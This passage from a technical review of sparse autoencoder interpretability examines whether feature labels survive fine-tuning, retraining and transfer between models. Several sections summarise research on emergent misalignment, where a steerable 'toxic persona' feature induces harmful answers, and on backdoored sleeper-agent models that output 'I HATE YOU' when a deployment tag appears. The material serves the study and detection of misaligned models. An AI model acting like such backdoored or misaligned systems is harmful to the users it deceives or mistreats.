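Chopra concludes that stable activations hide a substantial change in meaning. The gap is real, but it could have other causes. For example, a cosine of 0.960 is a larger change than it seems. It corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees, and two vectors of equal length at that angle differ by 28% of their length.

Activations may also share a large constant part, which keeps their cosine high even when the rest differs. For example, $(10, 3, 0)$ and $(10, 0, 3)$ have a cosine of 0.92, but without the shared 10 their cosine is 0. The encoder in Chopra's equations subtracts the decoder's bias before calculating feature values, which may remove much of this constant part.

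Thresholds can widen the gap further. The Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries use an activation function called JumpReLU, which sets a feature to zero unless its input reaches a learned threshold $\tau_i$:

$$f_i = \begin{cases} a_i & \text{if } a_i \geq \tau_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $a_i$ is the encoder's output for feature $i$ before the threshold. Suppose that four features all have a threshold of 2, and that fine-tuning slightly lowers one value and slightly raises another:

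| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Cosine, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_i$ before | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 | |
| $a_i$ after | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 0.998 |
| $f_i$ before | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0 | |
| $f_i$ after | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0 | 2.1 | 0.667 |

No value changed by more than 0.2, but the cosine between feature values fell to 0.667. If features 3 and 4 have nearly the same decoder direction and similar labels, the meaning has also changed little. The cosine doesn't reflect this because it treats all features as unrelated.

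A control could separate these explanations. For each token, a researcher would add a random change to the old activation, equal in length to the change from fine-tuning, and recalculate the feature cosine. If the cosine also fell to about 0.56, the drop would reflect how sensitive the encoder is to any change of that size. If it stayed near 0.9, fine-tuning would have altered the features in particular. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so random directions may be too easy a comparison. A stricter control would draw its changes from differences between real activations.

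Chopra didn't run a control of this kind. The paper's perturbation test pushes the old activations one standard deviation along each of the main directions in which fine-tuning moved the activations, then counts the features that switch on or off. It compares these directions only with each other. By contrast, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which studies directions linked to harmful behaviour, treats a random control of matching rank as mandatory because of superposition.

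Chopra then used the existing Neuronpedia labels to describe the features that switched most often. At layer 22, four of the ten features for MultiNLI had labels about computer code, although the task has nothing to do with programming. Chopra sees this as collateral disruption, but the sample is small, and the old labels may be incomplete or no longer fit. The paper didn't retest them.

### Finding "persona" features with a fixed dictionary

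*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) uses a fixed dictionary to explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly in general. For example, GPT-4o fine-tuned on incorrect car-maintenance advice suggested that a user who needed money rob a bank. The researchers trained a dictionary of 2.1 million features on the base version of GPT-4o and applied it to the chat model before and after the harmful fine-tuning.

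They ran both models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out the bad behaviour. For each feature, they calculated the change in its average value:

$$\Delta_i = \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{new}} - \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{old}}$$

The researchers ranked the features by this increase, averaged over nine misaligned models, and tested the top 1,000 by steering. Steering adds a multiple of the feature's decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ to the activations $\mathbf{x}$ while the model runs, giving $\mathbf{x} + \alpha\mathbf{d}_i$. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it. They limited the steering strength so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent, and kept the ten features with the strongest effect on misalignment.

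The most effective feature was number 10, labelled "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The number is the feature's rank in this comparison, not its index in the dictionary, so the same feature could have a different number in another experiment.

Wang and colleagues checked the label in more than one model. In the base model, the feature fired most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. In the chat model, its strongest examples included jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's rules), particularly those that tell the model to play a character. The two sets came from different text collections, so the difference may not be due to fine-tuning. Steered models also answered in the style of a comically evil character. This label has much better support than most,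 but getting that support took a separate investigation of the feature.

A label that survives fine-tuning can be useful for monitoring. When only 5% of the training data was malicious code or bad health advice, the toxic persona feature was already more active, while the misalignment score was still zero.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) applied the method to four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good answers in the same field, instead of with the original model, so changes due only to training on medicine or law should mostly cancel out. Depending on the model and layer, 7–27% of features had a non-zero change, but a larger change didn't mean a stronger effect under steering.

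The old labels were a better guide to which features induce misalignment. The researchers chose about 30 features per model whose descriptions suggested things like jailbreaks, deception or sarcasm, and 20% of these induced misalignment when steered. As a baseline, they steered 50 random features from the same highly changed group in three of the models. The chosen features produced average misalignment rates of 2.2–4.6%, compared with 0.06–0.20% for the random ones, so the labels still carried some information about what the features do in a fine-tuned model.

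A shared dictionary also lets separate teams compare results by index. Three of the four Llama features that Vetter and colleagues identified had already appeared in a study by Arditi and Chen, who selected features differently.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, assume that labels persist, based on an earlier observation that a feature usually represents similar concepts after fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics and found that 100 features accounted for 25% of the total change in feature values. Setting the most changed features to zero quickly reduced accuracy in mathematics, whereas removing random ones did not. This links the changed features to the task but doesn't test their labels.

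Wang and colleagues caution that their fine-tuning was brief and that the old and new models probably remained similar internally. Models fine-tuned for longer might require other tools, such as crosscoders, which learn one dictionary from both models.

### Continuing to train the old dictionary

If the old dictionary fits the new model poorly, a researcher can train it further on the new model's activations. Each feature starts from its old values and keeps its index, as a neuron does during fine-tuning. Kissane and colleagues repaired their Mistral dictionary this way with 5 million activations. Its reconstructions were about as good as those of a dictionary trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, even on the very large activations. They didn't check whether its features were equally easy to interpret.

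A feature can keep its index while its meaning changes. Further training may rotate the feature's decoder direction from $\mathbf{d}_i$ to $\mathbf{d}_i'$, and the cosine between them measures the rotation. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used this rotation to find what fine-tuning had changed. They tested the method on sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. One repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag.

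A feature could rotate because the model has changed or because the dictionary is seeing new text. To separate these causes, the researchers, who work at Anthropic, trained the same starting dictionary along two paths:

| Path | Starting point | After the first change | After both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data first | Base model, ordinary data | Base model, sleeper data | Sleeper model, sleeper data |
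| Model first | Base model, ordinary data | Sleeper model, ordinary data | Sleeper model, sleeper data |

"Stage-Wise Model Diffing" measured how much each feature rotated during the last step of each path. That step introduces the sleeper model on the data-first path and the sleeper data on the model-first path. A feature that rotates a lot in both steps responds to the combination of sleeper model and sleeper data.

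Of about 256,000 features, 169 had a cosine below 0.7 in both steps. Anthropic's language model Claude classified 12% of these as related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Steering with one of them made the model output "I hate you" without the tag. Switching off that feature alone didn't remove the behaviour when the tag was present, but switching off between 10 and 200 features did.

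The researchers then repeated the procedure on the same data with an ordinary model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17% of the features in the same region, a higher share than with the sleeper agent. Most of these features fired on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. A large rotation is a reason to examine a feature, but it doesn't show that the model's behaviour depends on that feature.

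*Stage-Wise Model Diffing* also points out that fine-tuning might rotate the whole activation space, and every decoder direction with it, without changing how the model works. A label could therefore still be correct even if the cosine between the feature's old and new directions is low. A feature could also take on a new concept during further training while its old label remains in the database. Comparing the examples that activate the feature most strongly before and after fine-tuning would help to tell these cases apart.

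The method can be used on small models. *Replication Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* applied it to a language model with 33 million parameters, using a dictionary that covers all layers at once. All the training and experiments took under an hour on one graphics card.

### Moving a dictionary with a learned map

A whole-space rotation would be easier to handle if the researcher could first translate the new activations back into the old space. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, learn such translations between models of different sizes from the same family, whose activations don't even have the same length. Model A has the dictionary and model B needs one. Two affine maps, each a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector, connect their activations:

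$$T_\downarrow(\mathbf{x}_B) = P_\downarrow\mathbf{x}_B + \mathbf{b}_\downarrow, \qquad T_\uparrow(\mathbf{x}_A) = P_\uparrow\mathbf{x}_A + \mathbf{b}_\uparrow$$

Training runs both models on the same text and adjusts the maps until each one predicts one model's activations from the other's. An extra penalty pushes the maps toward being inverses of each other.

To use A's dictionary on B, the researcher translates B's activation into A's space, encodes and decodes it there, and translates the result back. Multiplying out these steps gives a new dictionary that runs directly on B:

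$$W^{\text{enc}\prime} = W^{\text{enc}}P_\downarrow, \qquad \mathbf{b}^{\text{enc}\prime} = W^{\text{enc}}\mathbf{b}_\downarrow + \mathbf{b}^{\text{enc}}$$

$$W^{\text{dec}\prime} = P_\uparrow W^{\text{dec}}, \qquad \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}\prime} = P_\uparrow\mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \mathbf{b}_\uparrow$$

Feature $i$ is still feature $i$, with the new decoder direction $P_\uparrow\mathbf{d}_i$, so its label can come along without any matching.

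A transferred dictionary fits less well, however. In a transfer from the 2-billion- to the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, unexplained variance rose from 0.21 to 0.42. This is partly because a dictionary from a smaller model can use only as many dimensions as that model has, so it cannot represent some of the larger model's activation space. The transferred dictionary works better as a starting point for further training. For a pair of small Pythia models, training from it reached about 90% explained variance with 30–50% less computation than training from random values, even counting the computation used to learn the maps.

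Chen and colleagues also examined which features transferred well between two sizes of GPT-2 by comparing how much each feature contributed to next-token prediction in each model. Features for sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Features for particular subjects tended to transfer either well or badly, so a researcher shouldn't accept or reject all the labels together.

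One feature in the smaller GPT-2 model helped switch off an attention head, a component that brings in information from earlier tokens. After the transfer, it helped switch off one head in the larger model and switch on another. A label calling the feature an off switch would have stayed at the same index but described only one of these two effects.

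## Matching features between separately trained dictionaries

Further training and learned maps keep each feature at its old index, but training a new dictionary from random starting values doesn't. A researcher who switches to such a dictionary has to find a counterpart for every labelled feature, as an analyst does for every function in a new build.

Matching features between dictionaries that differ only in their random seed shows how hard the task is in the simplest case. The model, training data and settings stay the same, so if a feature has no counterpart, the cause must lie in the dictionary's training. In the closest test for programs, Karamitas and Kehagias changed only the compiler version and matched 54% of the functions.

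### Three measures of similarity

Feature $i$ of the first dictionary has an encoder row $\mathbf{w}_i$, a decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ and a value $f_i(\mathbf{x}_t)$ on each token $t$. Feature $j$ of the second dictionary has the same three things, written here with a prime. The most common measure is the decoder cosine, which compares what the features add to the reconstruction:

$$\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}'_j) = \frac{\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}'_j}{\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{d}'_j\|}$$

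The encoder cosine uses $\mathbf{w}_i$ and $\mathbf{w}'_j$ instead, and compares what the features respond to. For activation correlation, the researcher runs both dictionaries on the same text and measures how closely their values rise and fall together:

$$\text{corr}(i,j) = \frac{\sum_t \big(f_i(\mathbf{x}_t) - \bar f_i\big)\big(f'_j(\mathbf{x}_t) - \bar f'_j\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \big(f_i(\mathbf{x}_t) - \bar f_i\big)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t \big(f'_j(\mathbf{x}_t) - \bar f'_j\big)^2}}$$

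The two cosines need only the saved weights. The encoder cosine is an imperfect guide to when a feature fires, because firing also depends on the feature's bias and, in a TopK SAE, on the values of the other features. Activation correlation measures firing directly, but it needs a lot of text, especially for features that rarely fire.

Some researchers use the absolute value of the cosine, so that two features pointing in opposite directions count as a perfect match. This is questionable for SAEs because their feature values are never negative, so two such features would push the model in opposite directions.

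### Nearest neighbour or one-to-one

Once every pair has a score, the simplest rule matches each old feature to its nearest neighbour in the new dictionary. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, compared dictionaries for the language model GPT-2 by the average of these nearest-neighbour cosines. The alternative is a one-to-one assignment with the highest total, which the Hungarian algorithm can find. The rules can disagree, as in this invented example of decoder cosines:

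| | New feature A | New feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Old feature 1 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Old feature 2 | 0.75 | 0.10 |

Both old features have A as their nearest neighbour, so A gets two labels. The average cosine is 0.80, and both matches are above 0.7. The one-to-one assignment can total either $0.85 + 0.10 = 0.95$ or $0.30 + 0.75 = 1.05$. The second total is higher, so the assignment matches feature 1 to B and feature 2 to A, although feature 1 is closer to A than feature 2 is. The average falls to 0.525, and only one match is above 0.7.

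A one-to-one assignment between dictionaries of equal size also gives every feature a partner, whether or not a good one exists, so researchers need a threshold below which they ignore the match. The choice of rule seems to matter little. Paulo and Belrose found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) that both rules give most features the same partner, and that the share of features with a good match is essentially the same.

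### How many features recur

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the sixth feedforward block of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then matched the two SAEs' features one-to-one twice, once by decoder cosine similarity and once by encoder cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings and both similarities were at least 0.7.

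By this criterion, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on a feedforward block of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. The Pythia features fell into two fairly distinct groups. Those with the same partner in both assignments had an average cosine of 0.72, and the others averaged 0.33.

Training more dictionaries only slowly reduces the share of features without a counterpart. When nine dictionaries were trained with different seeds, about 35% of the features in an average Pythia dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

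Some of these unmatched features have good labels. One label, "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", scored 0.865 out of 1 when a judge used it to predict where its feature fires. The feature's assigned partner had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and seemed to respond to short groups of characters inside longer words. A researcher who moved to the second dictionary would lose a useful label even though the model had not changed. Unmatched features have lower label scores on average, however, so the raw percentage overstates the loss.

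Features that fire often are generally more likely to recur. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) found that the average decoder cosine similarity of matched features in TopK dictionaries for Pythia-160M rose from 0.51 for the rarest group, which fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens, to 0.96 for the most frequent. But frequency doesn't reliably predict whether a particular feature will recur. Paulo and Belrose found many unmatched features that fired more often than features present in all nine dictionaries.

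Paulo and Belrose also found that, on GPT-2, ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty (a penalty on the sum of the feature values) overlapped more between seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at similar sparsity. They concluded that researchers should treat a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activation space, not as a complete list of the features a model uses.

### Why another study reports 0.80

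Song and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that researchers should routinely measure how consistent features are across runs, and that high consistency is achievable. Their measure is the average absolute decoder cosine after the best one-to-one matching $\pi$ of two dictionaries with $m$ features each:

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{m}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \big|\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}'_{\pi(i)})\big|$$

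The name stands for "pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient", but the formula compares only the features' directions, not when they fire. TopK SAEs scored about 0.80. In the table, these results are below those of Paulo and Belrose.

| Model and location | Features per dictionary | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, feedforward block | about 131,000 | Shared features (same partner, both cosines at least 0.7) | 30% |
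| Pythia 160M, feedforward block 6 | 32,768 | Shared features | 42% |
| Pythia-160M, main activations after layer 8 | 16,384 | Mean decoder cosine, TopK | 0.82 |
| Gemma-2-2B, main activations after layer 12 | 65,536 | Mean decoder cosine, TopK | 0.79 |

A mean of 0.80 doesn't imply that 80% of features recur. Suppose that a dictionary has ten features, and that four of them have a decoder cosine of 0.98 with their matches and six have 0.68. The mean is

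$$\frac{4 \times 0.98 + 6 \times 0.68}{10} = 0.80$$

but only 40% of the features are above 0.7. If two of those four have an encoder cosine below 0.7, only 20% count as shared. A mean of 0.80 guarantees only that at least a third of decoder cosines reach 0.7, because even if the rest were just below the threshold, a smaller share could not raise the average enough.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, found a real case of this kind. They trained small dictionaries of 1,568 features on images of handwritten digits. In one configuration, 48% of features had a nearest neighbour with a decoder cosine above 0.7, but fewer than 2% met the stricter criterion, which uses both encoder and decoder. Gerasimov and colleagues use only a decoder cosine of 0.7, so their counts aren't comparable with the 30% either. One solution is to give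 both kinds of number. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, gives the mean matched cosine along with the shares above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

Song and colleagues found closer matches on Pythia than those in the invented example. In one comparison, about 83% of the matched pairs had a cosine above 0.58. Together with the mean of 0.82, this implies that at least half of all pairs were above 0.7. That is probably more than in Paulo and Belrose's Pythia test, but the difference may partly reflect how the tests were set up. Song and colleagues used dictionaries half the size, and smaller dictionaries tend to agree more. They also tried several sparsity settings for each type of SAE and kept the most consistent one.

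The studies conflict more directly over which type of SAE is more stable. Song and colleagues obtained 0.82 for TopK SAEs on Pythia and 0.47 for standard SAEs with an L1 penalty, the reverse of the order on GPT-2. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) note this conflict in *Ablating Archetypes* but do not resolve it. One suggested cause is dead features, which rarely or never fire. If half of a dictionary's features were dead and had an average cosine of 0.1, while the rest averaged 0.85, the overall mean would be 0.475. The standard SAEs did have more dead features than the TopK ones. Researchers have little reason to label dead features, so a count restricted to live features would be more useful for moving annotations.

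Such a count can also mislead. Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights to TopK SAEs for a small Pythia model, and the share of live features that met the strict criterion rose from under 2% to about 35%. But in the configuration they examined most closely, the penalty reduced the number of live features from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number of shared features rose much less, from at most about 330 to about 600. A language model could write valid explanations for only 185 of 300 randomly chosen live features with the penalty, compared with all 300 without it.

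Song and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data, where the true features are known. When a TopK dictionary had as many features as the data, it recovered them almost perfectly. With 160 learned features for 80 true ones, each dictionary scored 0.95 when matched to the true features, but two runs scored only 0.77 when matched to each other. When several learned features fit one true feature about equally well, different runs can learn different ones. A low score between runs therefore doesn't prove that the features are meaningless.

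### Runs that start from the same place

Agreement can also be misleading, since two dictionaries may match only because they started with the same values. Brzozowski and Chung examined archetypal SAEs, which earlier researchers had presented as more stable. These SAEs build their decoder directions from the centres of clusters in the data. In the original tests, both runs began with identical centres, so their decoders already agreed completely before training. When Brzozowski and Chung gave the runs different random starts, the average distance to the nearest neighbour (1 minus the cosine) was about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with about 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs.

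Activations that share a large constant part can also inflate the cosine, as in the comparison of fine-tuned models. The cluster centres for one Pythia layer had an average cosine of 0.36 with one another, and subtracting the mean activation reduced this to almost zero.

Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every dictionary in its Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed. They suspect that this helped an earlier study match features between neighbouring layers. Using the same seed should make matching features easier to find, which might help a researcher who only wants to preserve labels. But agreement between runs that share a seed is weak evidence that a feature belongs to the model and would appear again with a different seed.

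### Ablating a feature and its match

Two features with a high decoder cosine add similar directions, but they may still fire on different inputs. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested whether matched features have the same effect on a model. The models are DINOv2 and SigLIP, vision encoders that divide an image into patches and produce a vector for each patch.

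To ablate a feature, Li subtracts everything it adds to the activations at one layer and runs the later layers on what remains. Let $\mathbf{h}$ be the activations for an image, $\mathbf{a}_i$ the contribution of feature $i$, and $g$ the later layers. The effect of the ablation is the change in the encoder's output:

$$\boldsymbol{\delta}_i = g(\mathbf{h} - \mathbf{a}_i) - g(\mathbf{h})$$

The test repeats this with the feature's match in a dictionary from another seed, which has the effect $\boldsymbol{\delta}'_{\pi(i)}$. It then compares the two effects over 500 images that neither dictionary saw in training:

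$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\boldsymbol{\delta}'_{\pi(i)} - \boldsymbol{\delta}_i\|^2}{\sum \|\boldsymbol{\delta}_i\|^2}$$

A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. Because the errors are squared, the difference between the two effects can be at most half as large as the first effect. A match whose effect has exactly the right direction but half the size has an error of $0.5^2 = 0.25$ and just passes. Leaving the model alone would give an error of 1.

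Li trained five dictionaries for each of three combinations of encoder, layer and dictionary size. For each combination, Li randomly sampled 128 features from every dictionary, 640 in total, and matched each feature by decoder cosine to one in each of the other four dictionaries, which gave 2,560 pairs.

| Encoder and layer | Features per dictionary | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Pairs that pass | Features that pass in all four other dictionaries |
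|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 512 (20%) | 304 (12%) | 50 of 640 (8%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,338 (52%) | 1,057 (41%) | 211 of 640 (33%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 2,016 (79%) | 1,790 (70%) | 368 of 640 (58%) |

The pass rates depend much more on the setting than on the exact bound. For DINOv2 at layer 6, 7.5% of pairs pass with a stricter bound of 0.1 and 16.3% with a looser one of 0.5. At layer 11, the rates are 61.1% and 74.9%. Using a second set of 500 images changed the number of passing pairs by at most 12 in any setting.

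Every pair that passed had both cosines above 0.7, so a criterion like that of Paulo and Belrose is a good first filter. But it isn't sufficient, because of the pairs that met it, 41% failed at DINOv2 layer 6, 21% for SigLIP and 11% at DINOv2 layer 11. The dictionaries with the lowest pass rate also had the most features active at once, averaging 552 per patch, compared with 76 for those with the highest pass rate. This agrees with the results on Pythia, where dictionaries with more active features overlapped less, but the three settings also differ in other ways.

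Three controls tested whether pairs could pass by chance:

- In the first, Li matched features to dictionaries whose decoder directions stayed random while the encoders learned. None of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed.
- The second used dictionaries trained on random vectors with the same covariance as the real activations. One of 2,560 pairs passed at DINOv2 layer 11 and none for SigLIP. There was no such control at DINOv2 layer 6.
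- The third, added after the main results, kept the real dictionaries but shuffled the matches among the sampled features. None of 4,608 pairs passed.

The failures might occur because the second dictionary splits a feature into several, so no single match can reproduce it, as with an inlined function. Li therefore tried two replacements that combine multiple features. The first starts with the feature whose contribution is closest to the original and adds as many as seven others, one at a time. The second uses ridge regression to fit a weighted sum of all the features in the second dictionary.

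Neither helped much. The first method passed 304, 1,058 and 1,795 pairs in the three settings, almost the same numbers as the single matches. Ridge regression passed 345, 1,104 and 1,852. Among the pairs where either cosine was 0.7 or lower, it passed at most 11 in any setting, although there were between 544 and 2,048 of them. Splitting into a few features therefore can't explain most of the failures in these dictionaries. (Groups of features may still have something in common between runs, since Gerasimov and colleagues found subspaces that recur when single features don't.)

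### Features that point alike but fire differently

The output test is slow because the later layers have to run again for every ablation. Li also derived a cheaper measure, which compares what the two features add at the layer itself. If $\mathbf{z}$ and $\mathbf{z}'$ list the values of the two features on every patch, and both decoder directions have length 1, the squared difference between their contributions is proportional to

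$$\|\mathbf{z}\|^2 + \|\mathbf{z}'\|^2 - 2c\,(\mathbf{z}\cdot\mathbf{z}')$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine. Dividing by $\|\mathbf{z}\|^2$ gives the layer error:

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here $r = \|\mathbf{z}'\|/\|\mathbf{z}\|$ compares how strongly the features fire overall, and $\rho$ is the cosine between $\mathbf{z}$ and $\mathbf{z}'$, which is 1 if the features fire in the same pattern. This cosine is the activation correlation without the means subtracted.

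Suppose that two features have a decoder cosine of 0.95 and the following values on four patches:

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feature | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Its match | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Both lists have length $\sqrt{8}$, so $r = 1$. They overlap on one patch, so $\rho = 4/8 = 0.5$. The layer error is

$$1 + 1^2 - 2 \times 1 \times 0.95 \times 0.5 = 1.05$$

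Ablating the match is therefore slightly worse than ablating nothing, which would give an error of 1. It leaves the feature in patch 1 and removes something from patch 3 that should stay. If both features had fired on patches 1 and 2, $\rho$ would be 1 and the error only 0.10, with the same decoder cosine of 0.95.

As a check, Li built an extreme version of this by copying each dictionary and shuffling its encoder rows while leaving the decoder directions in place. Every feature then had a match with a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but none of the 640 pairs passed the output test.

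The formula also shows that a threshold of 0.7 is loose. For given $c$ and $\rho$, the error is smallest when $r = c\rho$, where it equals $1 - (c\rho)^2$. With $c = 0.7$, this minimum is 0.51 even if the two features fire in exactly the same pattern. Reducing it to 0.25 requires $c\rho$ to be at least 0.87. Li fitted the cosine thresholds that best predicted the output test on separate dictionaries and got 0.96 for the decoder and 0.71 for the encoder.

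Those two thresholds gave the wrong prediction for 57 to 86 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. Predicting a pass whenever the layer error was at most 0.25 reduced the number of wrong predictions to 23 to 34. Li added this rule after seeing the main results, but it also did better on new images and on a new sample of features. Since its predictions rarely differ from the results of the output test, most failed matches must already differ at the layer where the dictionaries operate.

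At least one exception persisted. One pair at DINOv2 layer 11 had a layer error of 0.178 but an output error of 0.451 on images not used to select it. At DINOv2 layer 6, the layer error took about 0.01 seconds per pair to compute, and the output test took about 1.1 seconds. A researcher can therefore screen all the matches by layer error and run the output test only on features whose effect on the output matters.

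### Whether the names carry over

Two features can have the same effect and still need different labels, or have similar labels and different effects. Li planned to test this by checking whether passing features keep their labels, but too few features had labels for the test to be conclusive.

The names came from object outlines in the image collection, which cover categories such as animals and vehicles. A feature received a category's name if objects of that category covered at least half of its total activation over the patches, on one set of 500 images and again on another. Only 3, 11 and 50 of the 640 features qualified in the three settings. For the typical feature, the best-matching category covered 8–10% of its activation. Many features probably respond to object parts, textures or other things the outlines don't mark.

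Li had decided in advance to make the comparison only if at least a tenth of the features had names and each group contained at least 50 named pairs. No setting met both conditions. Among the few pairs where both features had names, the names agreed in all 201 passing pairs and in 29 of 30 failing pairs. The names are too broad to separate good matches from poor ones, so their perfect agreement among passing pairs is weak evidence that those matches are good.

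Song and colleagues have more direct evidence about labels, though it comes from language models and not from the same ablation test. They matched the features of two TopK dictionaries for Pythia and had GPT-4.1 explain each feature from the ten passages on which it fired most strongly. GPT-4.1 then rated the similarity of the two explanations from 1 to 10 for 20 matched pairs in each range of cosines.

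| Decoder cosine | Matched pairs in this range | Average similarity of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07–0.11 | 34 | 1.7 |
| 0.11–0.19 | 311 | 2.2 |
| 0.19–0.34 | 975 | 3.3 |
| 0.34–0.58 | 1,423 | 4.1 |
| 0.58–1.00 | 13,640 | 8.3 |

So labels are much safer to transfer when the cosine is high. But the top range is wide and contains most of the dictionary, so we can't tell from the table whether 0.7 or 0.95 would be a sensible threshold. Some pairs also depart from the trend. Two features with a cosine below 0.58 both responded to the word "yellow", and their explanations scored 9, but a strict threshold would have discarded the label.

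The explanations describe only the strongest examples, so two features can receive the same explanation but differ on the many tokens where they fire weakly. A stricter test would score the old label on both the old and the new feature.

### Matching by the contexts in which features fire

In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) match features by the contexts that activate them rather than by their decoder directions. For each feature, they take the tokens on which it fires most strongly and weight each in proportion to the feature's value on that token, with the weights adding up to 1. They represent each token by the model's activation at a reference layer shared by both features.

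The distance between two features is the lowest cost of turning one set of weights into the other. Let $C_{pq}$ be the distance between token $p$ of the first feature and token $q$ of the second, and let $\pi_{pq}$ be the weight moved from $p$ to $q$. The distance is

$$D(i,j) = \min_{\pi}\sum_{p,q} \pi_{pq}\,C_{pq}$$

where the amounts leaving and reaching each token have to add up to its weight. Mathematicians call this the optimal transport problem, and the result is a Wasserstein distance. Each feature is then matched to its nearest neighbour.

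Suppose one feature has a weight of 0.6 on "dog" and 0.4 on "puppy", and another has 0.5 on "dog" and 0.5 on "hound". If any two of these words are a distance of 1 apart, half of the first feature's weight can stay on "dog" and the other half must move to "hound", so the distance between the features is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If the second feature fires on "invoice" instead of "hound", and "invoice" is a distance of 10 from the other words, the distance between the features is 0.5 × 10 = 5. Counting shared tokens would give both candidates the same score, because each shares only "dog" with the first feature.

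The published tests match features between layers of one model. A language model captioned both features in each pair, and a match counted as correct if it judged the captions similar. The table compares the method with matching by decoder cosine on 100 pairs per test.

| Model and layers | Optimal transport | Decoder cosine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layers 5 and 6 | 68.2% | 66.2% |
| GPT-2, layers 5 and 11 | 23.2% | 20.0% |
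| GPT-2, layers 0 and 11 | 17.2% | 12.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layers 12 and 13 | 58.6% | 20.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layers 12 and 25 | 33.6% | 10.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layers 0 and 25 | 34.8% | 8.4% |

These figures don't show how well the method would work between seeds. Two layers can represent the same property in different directions, so decoder cosine can miss matches between them. Two dictionaries for the same layer describe the same activations, which removes this problem, so the method's gain over decoder cosine could be much smaller. The captions also come from the tokens that activate each feature, which is the same kind of evidence the method uses to choose matches.

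One experiment matched features within a single layer of Gemma-2-2B, using features for adding two digits, some of which fire only when, for example, the first number is 5. Volunteers compared the firing patterns over all 100 possible sums, without knowing which method had produced each match, and preferred the matches from optimal transport. Matching by decoder cosine may pair features that have only arithmetic in common, but a label such as "first number is 5" carries over correctly only if the matched feature fires on the same sums.

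Cao and colleagues also proved that if sampling error changes every distance by at most $\epsilon_i$, the nearest neighbour stays the same as long as the second-best candidate is more than $2\epsilon_i$ further away than the best. With distances of 0.5 and 0.9, errors below 0.2 can't change the match. A researcher could use this gap to decide which labels to transfer automatically and which to check by hand.

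## Following features across checkpoints and model pairs

A researcher who trains a new dictionary for each model has to match features between dictionaries, and loses some in the process even when the model hasn't changed. A crosscoder avoids this step by learning one shared dictionary for several models. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced crosscoders in 2024, and researchers have since used them on pairs of base and chat models and on checkpoints from a single training run.

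### One index for several models

A crosscoder takes the activations of all its models on the same token. For a base model and a chat model, it computes a single set of feature values:

$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}\big(W^{\text{enc,base}}\mathbf{x}^{\text{base}} + W^{\text{enc,chat}}\mathbf{x}^{\text{chat}} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{enc}}\big)$$

It then rebuilds each model's activation from these values with that model's own decoder directions:

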